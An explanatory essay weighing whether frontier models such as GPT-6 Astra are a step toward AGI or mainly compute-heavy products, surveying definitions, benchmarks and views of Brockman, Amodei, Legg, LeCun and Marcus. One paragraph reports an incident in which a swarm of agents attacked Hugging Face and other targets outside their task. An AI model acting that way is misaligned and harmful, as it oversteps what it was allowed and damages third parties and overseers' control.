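# Is Frontier AI a Step Toward AGI or Mainly a Compute-Intensive Product, and What Can Users' Reports Tell Us?

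## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about what that requires. They also disagree about whether frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) are real progress toward AGI or products whose gains come mostly from enormous spending on computing. The argument is years old, but it intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and prominent people in the industry said within days that AGI had arrived.

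### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had an AGI clause) and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

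Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification, writing on X, "AGI has arrived." Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had not yet booked the revenue from the 400,000 further chips Huang mentioned in the same post. The article grants that none of this makes him wrong. OpenAI's official account listed results in its launch posts on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and did not use the word "AGI" at all.

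Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

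Marcus was mostly right about definitions. The AGI Society, a research association for the field, examined both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. The Next Web does attribute to Brockman one of OpenAI's phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans". But Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase meant, what the systems were smarter at, and which tools were being used. The complaint about evidence fits Huang's post better than it fits the launch, which came with a long table of scores, although nobody had settled which scores would count.

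### How companies build and run these models

Astra and its rivals grew out of large language models. Their training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts the next word across a vast body of text. The developer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who argues that this task is broader than it looks because good predictions require knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Pretraining also takes a great deal of hardware. Siegler quotes Aidan Clark of OpenAI saying that Astra was the first model the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing.

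The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works most easily on verifiable tasks, where a computer can quickly check the result, such as writing code with tests or a formal proof. No person has to grade the attempts, so a developer can run a huge number of them. Much ordinary work, such as negotiating or deciding whom to hire, can't be checked this way.

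OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend). It does not break down their contributions, and Brockman declined to discuss the architecture with Stratechery. Outsiders therefore lack the numbers to determine how much of Astra's improvement came from money and how much from better methods.

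Spending continues after training. Inference compute is the computing a model uses when it answers or acts, and current models can use a lot of it because they work through long chains of reasoning before they reply. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* cites cost estimates by the researcher François Chollet for an older model, OpenAI's o3, on his abstract puzzle test, ARC-AGI. He estimated about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

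An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools toward a goal. It reads a screen or a file, selects an action, gets the result and repeats. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and it can change a result a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on this test of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A benchmark score therefore reflects the model, the harness and the budget together. People disagree about whether the harness's share should count toward intelligence. Brockman told Stratechery that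 whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, while Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers warning that Astra's record scores owe much to heavy prompt optimisation.

Astra's main rivals at its launch were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also in the comparison. No model led on every benchmark in OpenAI's own table. Astra led on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 97.6% against 90.2% for the best Claude model. Claude Fable 5.1 led on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 65.0% to 57.2% with tools allowed, and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, by 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI later dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

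### Four definitions of AGI

By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and a group of researchers planning a book wanted a name for the older ambition of building machines with general abilities. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) gives this history and adds that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, though almost nobody noticed.

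The meaning of AGI has since shifted in two directions. Science News describes how it narrowed from any task a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. Meanwhile, Musser reports that many people now say AGI when they mean what the field's pioneers called superintelligence, a system well beyond human level. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

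Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this requires both breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. Johnson objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If machines made translation nearly free, for example, translation might stop counting as valuable work, and the threshold for AGI would shift without any change in the machines.

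In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid of breadth and performance. Performance runs from "emerging" (about level with an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) up to superhuman. Separating the two is useful because some systems are strong on one and weak on the other. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

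In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed measuring AGI as a percentage. They scored AI systems on ten cognitive domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, a standard model in psychology. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 57%, according to Fortune (2026). The total doesn't show whether a system is middling in every domain or excellent in half of them and very poor in the rest.

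The remaining definition is Chollet's, which equates intelligence with efficiency at learning new skills.

### One model, several verdicts

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to current agent benchmarks. Its comparison table has only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes how the review sorts the rest into direct evaluations of Astra, results from older systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable test. The Society concludes that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI.

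Two analysts at the consultancy Forrester instead class Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI, using their own criteria of learning, collaboration and tool-building. According to Diario TI, they also concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. The two assessments share most of their facts but differ on how many gaps a system can have and still count as AGI.

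Each definition, applied to the published results, gives roughly this:

| Definition | Evidence that bears on it | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks), 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | Nearer on autonomy; superiority at "most" work unproven |
| *Levels of AGI*: breadth and performance | Broad but uneven results | A grade instead of a yes or no; Forrester, on its own scale, says "competent" |
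| Ten cognitive domains | 57% for GPT-5, a model 13 months older | GPT-5 fell well short; Astra needs its own score |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI-3 | Real progress, but ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
| Generality alone, at any level | The open-ended range of things a user can ask for | AGI, as language models already were in 2023 |

The last row gives the position of Agüera y Arcas, who argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford that AGI was already here. At the other end, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of their tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

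In the Charter row, the 41.4% score is the share of the test a model completed. It doesn't show whether a person would have done better, which is the comparison the Charter requires. The achievements of different systems also shouldn't be added together for this row. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

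The spread of verdicts on Astra doesn't prove that AGI isn't here, because people who put the threshold in different places will go on disagreeing whatever the model can do. Huxiu draws the bolder conclusion that it does, reasoning that the argument would have stopped if a model had really crossed the threshold. At most, the disagreement shows that Astra hasn't crossed the highest threshold that anyone defends. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales makes that point more directly, telling Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

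### Three meanings of "a step toward AGI"

Someone who calls Astra a step toward AGI may mean that it already has some of the abilities an AGI would have. Researchers can check this by testing abilities one at a time, as Hendrycks and his colleagues did. But having some of the abilities doesn't imply that the rest will follow. If a system scores 57%, further development might or might not raise the score.

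Others mean that current models are a point on a trend that leads to AGI. Brockman took this view in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* when he said of text models that the debate was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". This forecast depends on the models continuing to improve, and on the improvement being in what AGI requires. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up AGI before companies did, doubts that they are improving in the right direction. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person, and would learn and reason better, without consuming vast computing power on the simplest query. If he is right, even very rapid improvement in today's models would not lead to AGI.

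A third possibility is that current models are a component that later systems will need. Agüera y Arcas points out that language models can already use other computational modules to compensate for their weaknesses. A future system that learned continually might use a language model for its knowledge of the world, even if no language model could become an AGI by itself. This is the most modest of the three claims and the hardest to test in advance, because confirming it requires the later system to exist.

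### Two meanings of "mainly a compute-intensive product"

One version of the product view is that the gains come from spending rather than better methods. Testing this would require holding computing fixed and measuring how much improvement remains. A training run on 100,000 GPUs shows that OpenAI spent heavily, but not that the spending caused the gains. The harness results count against a simple version of this view, because the improvement came from better handling of memory. In ARC Prize's figures, the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning raised the score and cut the cost at every level of reasoning effort.

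The other version is that people mistake commercial success for evidence of generality. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users and that perhaps 300 million people a week ask it health questions. These numbers show that people find the product useful, but search engines also have enormous audiences, and nobody takes that as a sign of general intelligence. Users may be paying mostly for speed. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself but does it faster.

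This criticism is harder to make under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that definition, the work employers pay to have a model do is at least weak evidence of AGI, so a critic can't dismiss revenue completely without rejecting the definition.

### Which of these claims can both be true

Under most definitions of a step toward AGI, frontier AI can be both a step and a compute-intensive product. A system that used enormous amounts of compute to acquire half of the human cognitive abilities still has those abilities, so it is partly there. Similarly, a later system may need a component regardless of how much compute went into making it. Chollet's definition is the exception because it measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so needing a huge amount of compute for each new skill counts against the system.

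The trend claim is more vulnerable because it is compatible with gains that come from spending only while the spending can keep growing. If progress depends on ever larger budgets, and money, chips or electricity run short before AGI, the trend stops early and the forecast is false. The two camps do disagree here, and their disagreement depends on facts about costs and returns that have little to do with how anyone defines intelligence.

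The complaint about commercial success is that sales and user numbers are poor evidence, which conflicts with none of the three meanings of "step". A person can accept it and still believe, based on test results, that Astra is a large advance. "Mainly a product" fully conflicts with "a step" only if it is taken to mean "merely a product". That stronger claim implies that the models have none of the abilities in question and no place in a later system that has them. Neither the size of OpenAI's computing bill nor Nvidia's interest in the outcome is enough to establish that.

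## The case that current systems are a step toward AGI

People who think frontier models are leading toward AGI rarely rely on a single result. They point to a pattern, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One system now does many unrelated kinds of work.
2. It improves on tests that researchers built to defeat earlier methods.
3. Training on verifiable tasks has carried over, to some extent, to other tasks.
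4. No barrier that sceptics have proposed so far has held.
5. Therefore the same line of development probably leads on toward generality.

The claim about barriers matters most because the record of past barriers is the main reason to expect progress to continue. Breadth, better scores and carry-over describe what models can already do, and a person could accept all three and still expect progress to stall next year.

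### What one system already does

Breadth is the easiest part of the case to establish. Business Standard lists jobs that OpenAI says Astra can do largely on its own once it has a goal, including updating records, researching a topic online, building a website and troubleshooting software. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* adds tax returns, architectural visualisations and a job search that took Astra under three minutes and would take a person five hours. These are OpenAI's own examples, so they show what the model can do when things go well but not how often that happens. Even so, they cover a much wider range of work than a narrow system such as a chess program or spam filter can do.

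ARC-AGI-3 is hard for earlier methods because it gives the player no instructions. Business Standard reports that Astra, with the harness that preserved its reasoning, used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize does not call this AGI because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world.

The evidence for carry-over is weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims large gains in law and translation as well as in mathematics and coding. He doesn't attribute them to training on verifiable tasks, but they are what one would expect if such training taught a model something more general. Larger pretraining runs or training on human-graded answers could produce the same gains. Some carry-over is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much there is without a breakdown of these causes.

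### The argument that AGI is already here

Some scholars think current models are already broad enough to count as AGI. In February 2026, *Nature* published an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They concluded that current large language models already have general intelligence of the human kind. The philosophy site Daily Nous reported on the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which includes the main passages and many replies from philosophers.

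Chen and his colleagues begin with how people judge one another. Nobody looks inside another person's head to verify understanding. People infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and the authors want the same standard for machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, explains that they look for breadth across domains and for depth within each one, and that they sort the evidence into three tiers:

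- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study at the university in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

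Chen and coauthors say frontier models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans from counting as generally intelligent. Chen's summary is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Comparing models with individual people is a fair way to rule out demands for perfection. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a critique of the comment, notes that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. A system might be flexible and competent in many fields, and so fit the first term, without matching people across most cognitive tasks, as the second requires. Several of the comment's replies to objections hold for one term but not the other.

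### Is it only pattern-matching?

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson explains that if models did only this, they would have to fail on truly new problems. The expert tier is good evidence against this prediction. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so a model can't win a gold medal by looking up the answers. A critic can still make the weaker claim that models solve new problems only when they are of familiar kinds. Olympiads can't refute that claim, but the mathematics results of November 2026 would count against it if they hold up.

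Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, argued that good answers would never be enough to show intelligence. A sufficiently large look-up table could in principle produce the right response to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He's right about that, but it's less clear that we can learn much about language models from this example. Somebody has to work out the answers before putting them in a table, and nobody has done that when a model solves a problem that no mathematician has solved.

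In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objected that only humans are really black boxes. Engineers know how a language model works. Training adjusts it statistically to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). He thinks this explains what models do without any need to add intelligence, and he would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. It's hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since engineers might always come to understand it completely. People would fail the test too if neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, but then his argument would no longer depend on the mechanism.

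Maudlin has a better point about evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop might also stock convincing imitations. Similarly, a model's score on a hard exam supports a narrower conclusion than the same score from a person. When a person passes, the examiner can infer many abilities that the exam didn't test, because the examiner knows what people who pass such exams are usually like. This is a real problem for Chen and his colleagues, who want to draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour in people and models.

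It also weakens their reply about hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently. They point out that people have false memories and biases too. But another reader on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are much harder to predict. A system that can signal when it needs help is more useful than one that can't, even if both have the same error rate.

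### Does it need a body, or goals of its own?

In response to the objection that intelligence requires a body, Chen and his colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that demanding a body is an anthropocentric bias.

Daniel Story pointed out that the comment's informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, is already anthropocentric, and that some human cognition consists of controlling a body. By that definition, the alien on the radio could be brilliant and still fall short of AGI. Will Conner added that many people who care about embodiment think a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which doesn't require a human body. Agents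 that operate computers already do this to some degree, so they answer Conner better than the example of Hawking does. But this answer doesn't work if the definition of AGI includes fixing a car.

The authors concede that models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only after a user starts a task, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever asked. Conner objected that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the example assumes it doesn't. The Oracle also wouldn't meet the autonomy requirement for AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

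The concession may now be out of date. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. People had started the run, so the agents didn't act entirely unprompted, but they pursued aims that weren't in their instructions. That is part of what Conner was asking for, though in an alarming form.

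The comment's weakest reply is to the objection that children pick up concepts from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner would have an obvious advantage if both players then had to learn a different game, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence has no reason to accept this reply.

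### The argument from the trend

Brockman and Amodei put more emphasis on where the models are going. At the Astra launch, Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Formosa Deportiva, his reasons were that models are solving "unsolved 100-year-old math problems" and that people can also use them to speed up the economy and in their personal lives. The combination matters because a specialised theorem prover might solve such problems but be no use for anything else on his list. His claim is hard to refute because he also allows that the previous model or the next one might be the one that marks the creation of AGI.

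Amodei makes the case more explicitly. He notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also appeals to scaling laws, which he says predict that general cognitive capabilities will grow with computing power and have more than a decade of evidence behind them. If they hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to picture 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which is far beyond most definitions of AGI. In the same essay he allows that this "could also be considerably further out".

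The scaling laws are less direct evidence than this suggests. They relate the resources used in training to the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. That lower loss means greater general ability is an interpretation. In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel told Shane Legg of Google DeepMind that the loss is "just a number" and asked how anyone should interpret it. Legg called that a hard question.

In September 2026 Amodei added that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He has a commercial interest in people believing that his company's technology is powerful, but he made the claim while arguing that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which doesn't obviously serve that interest.

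### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg has been making a version of the trend argument since long before models like Astra existed. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* traces his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post. He had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and come to believe that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought this growth would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use it, and that they probably would. His reasoning may be flawed in other ways, but he can't have fitted it to the success of today's language models.

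His target is also fairly modest. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that "minimal AGI" means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after that. It would cover everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

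Others were celebrating in September, but Legg called it premature to say that AGI had arrived and remained "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he found some of the models' work impressive but didn't think they met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI, which gives him a motive to say this, but his longstanding forecast would also lead one to expect it.

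Inc. Russia has since reported that Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but it doesn't quote him or give his reasons. The outlet connects the change with November's run of results in mathematics and physics, though Legg may have had something else in mind. By his own definitions, proving a new theorem would be closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, which is about what most people can do. The increase is also modest. It takes the odds from even to about 1.9 to 1, so the evidence that persuaded him only needed to be about twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't.

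### Barriers that fell and barriers that stand

Sceptics have often been wrong about how quickly models would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, found that its median expert had underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. Some specific weaknesses have also disappeared. David Duffy, another reader on Daily Nous, suggested that current models' poor spatial reasoning might prove as temporary as earlier chatbots' inability to do arithmetic.

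Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and review. In a large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

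None of this shows that the earlier dates are right. A forecaster who moves a date from 2060 to 2047 has changed their mind, but neither date has been tested yet. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody's accuracy can be checked. They also report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A 13-year shift in experts' answers therefore deserves some caution, although it would be odd to ignore several methods moving in the same direction.

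Some barriers remain. In 2023 Legg told Patel that the benchmarks of the time didn't measure episodic memory, the ability to learn quickly from particular experiences. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still listed memory, continual learning and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026. Astra came later, and its harness showed how much difference preserving a model's reasoning between steps makes, but keeping notes during a game isn't the same as learning from one job how to do the next.

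Hassabis doesn't expect these problems to last long. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. He also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his public dates may not purely reflect what he believes.

The claim that no barrier has held is therefore too strong, because although many have fallen, some of the most important remain. If we assume that these will fall too, no barrier could ever count against the trend. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by replacing each barrier that falls with a new one. Either side would have a better argument if it named a task in advance and predicted whether AI systems would be able to do it by a given date.

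### From breadth and trend to generality

Generality depends on what a system can't do as well as on its breadth, the number of things it can do. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Patel he would test for it with a wide range of cognitive tasks and a measure of human performance on each. If a system matched people on all of them, researchers would then look for a new task on which it fell below human level. He would call the system AGI only if they tried and failed to find one. The Decoder gives a more demanding version, in which teams search for months with full access to every detail of the system.

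A longer list of successes can't replace that search. Marcus says Astra meets only one or two of his ten criteria, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* in Business Today. His criteria may be too demanding, as Forrester argued, but Legg's test suggests a less contentious way to measure progress, by recording how long it takes to find a gap and how ordinary the gap is. If experts needed months to find something that most people can do and the best model can't, breadth would be turning into generality.

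A trend has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show where progress will end. Rising scores are consistent with models eventually matching people at nearly all cognitive work, but also with models excelling at tasks a computer can check and staying unreliable at the rest. Steady gains at tasks a computer can't check, such as negotiating or deciding whom to hire, would therefore be better evidence that current systems are a step toward AGI than another record in mathematics.

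The acceleration that Amodei describes doesn't settle the matter by itself, since models could be moving faster toward either future. But if AI systems are becoming useful researchers, they might help people invent whatever is missing, such as a way to learn continually. A gap in today's models would then be weaker evidence about later systems. This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it changes the original argument, because "the same line of development" now has to include methods that nobody has invented. Current models could still be a step toward AGI even if the AGI they helped build worked quite differently.

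## The case that current systems are mainly compute-intensive products

Sceptics reply that today's models lack basic abilities that the current method can't supply. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models learn far too slowly and understand too little of the physical world. Gary Marcus thinks they generalise too unreliably. On either view, more computing improves the product without bringing AGI much closer.

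Other critics accept that the models are capable and will improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as an ordinary technology that will spread at an ordinary pace, without a moment when AGI changes everything. They could be right even if LeCun and Marcus are wrong about the method.

### LeCun's argument from driving

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, by working with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of training data still have no level-5 car, meaning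 one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

Gairola (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* that LeCun had used the example before, including at a summit in India in February. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he argues that millions of hours of recorded driving should be enough to train a system that simply imitates people, yet it hasn't happened. That much data would be more than enough if machines learned anywhere near as efficiently as people do, so he concludes that they must be missing something other than data.

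One user on X answered that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". That is true, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. The user also concedes much of LeCun's view, since LeCun thinks people drive well after so little practice because they already understand how the world works. It would be fairer to compare the teenager with a model that has finished pretraining, which also brings a lot of earlier learning to new tasks and can learn some of them quickly, as Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

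Another user said that "superhuman" self-driving cars were already carrying customers, but gave no accident figures to support the word. Driverless taxis do operate, so it would be wrong to conclude from LeCun's argument that AI can't drive. But they work only in areas their operators have chosen, which falls short of level 5. They are good evidence of what machines can do, but because they took years of engineering, they are poor evidence of how quickly machines learn.

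Some definitions of AGI cover only work at a computer, which excludes driving. Someone who holds one of these definitions can accept LeCun's claims about cars and still ask whether models are as inefficient at learning office work.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun explains his theory in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Text is unusually easy to predict because there are a limited number of words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video, because video contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun wants systems to find a simpler description of a scene and predict in those terms. Physicists do something similar when they use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to calculate a gas's pressure without tracking each molecule.

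He also wants systems to have a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. Such a system can plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal, even in new situations. A "pure" language model doesn't search this way, he says, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may encounter. They can cover the common questions but will always miss some rare ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look "totally stupid" on one of those.

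The objection about search fits older models better than current ones. LeCun himself says that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models. Astra also seems to have built something like a world model, at least for small games. In one ARC-AGI-3 environment, it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, and worked out what each control did. Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He now sees the ability's robustness as the key question. Questioning its robustness is a much weaker objection than saying the method can't produce a world model at all, although a puzzle with fixed rules is very different from the physical world LeCun has in mind.

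LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he objects to trying to get there with language models alone. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he named after "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the alternative. If he's right, language models could be a step toward AGI only as a component of a later system.

### Marcus on unreliable generalisation

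Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training. According to R&D World, his examples in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society included models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands for a user who wanted three. He doesn't expect scaling to fix this. He compared the scaling laws to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Moore's law held for decades and then, he said, "ran out".

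Individual failures like these make a weak case because the next model often corrects them. Marcus has a stronger argument about trust. If nobody can predict which easy task a model will get wrong, somebody has to check all of its work, however good it is on average. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, got GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours." One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it illustrates that a model can complete a task and still need supervision.

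Benchmarks don't measure this difference well. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro say that researchers long regarded benchmark progress as valuable but not enough to establish reliability or genuine generalisation. They accuse people who now claim AGI has been achieved of weakening the term. In a summary reproduced in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro adds that completely different processes can produce the same output. This matters because the process determines how a system performs on unfamiliar problems.

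When Astra came out, Marcus expected it to do best in domains where a computer can verify the answer, and he thinks the Riemann proof fits that pattern. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics. Medicine has nothing comparable. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison understates Claude's abilities, because Claude is a general-purpose model and Deep Blue could only play chess.

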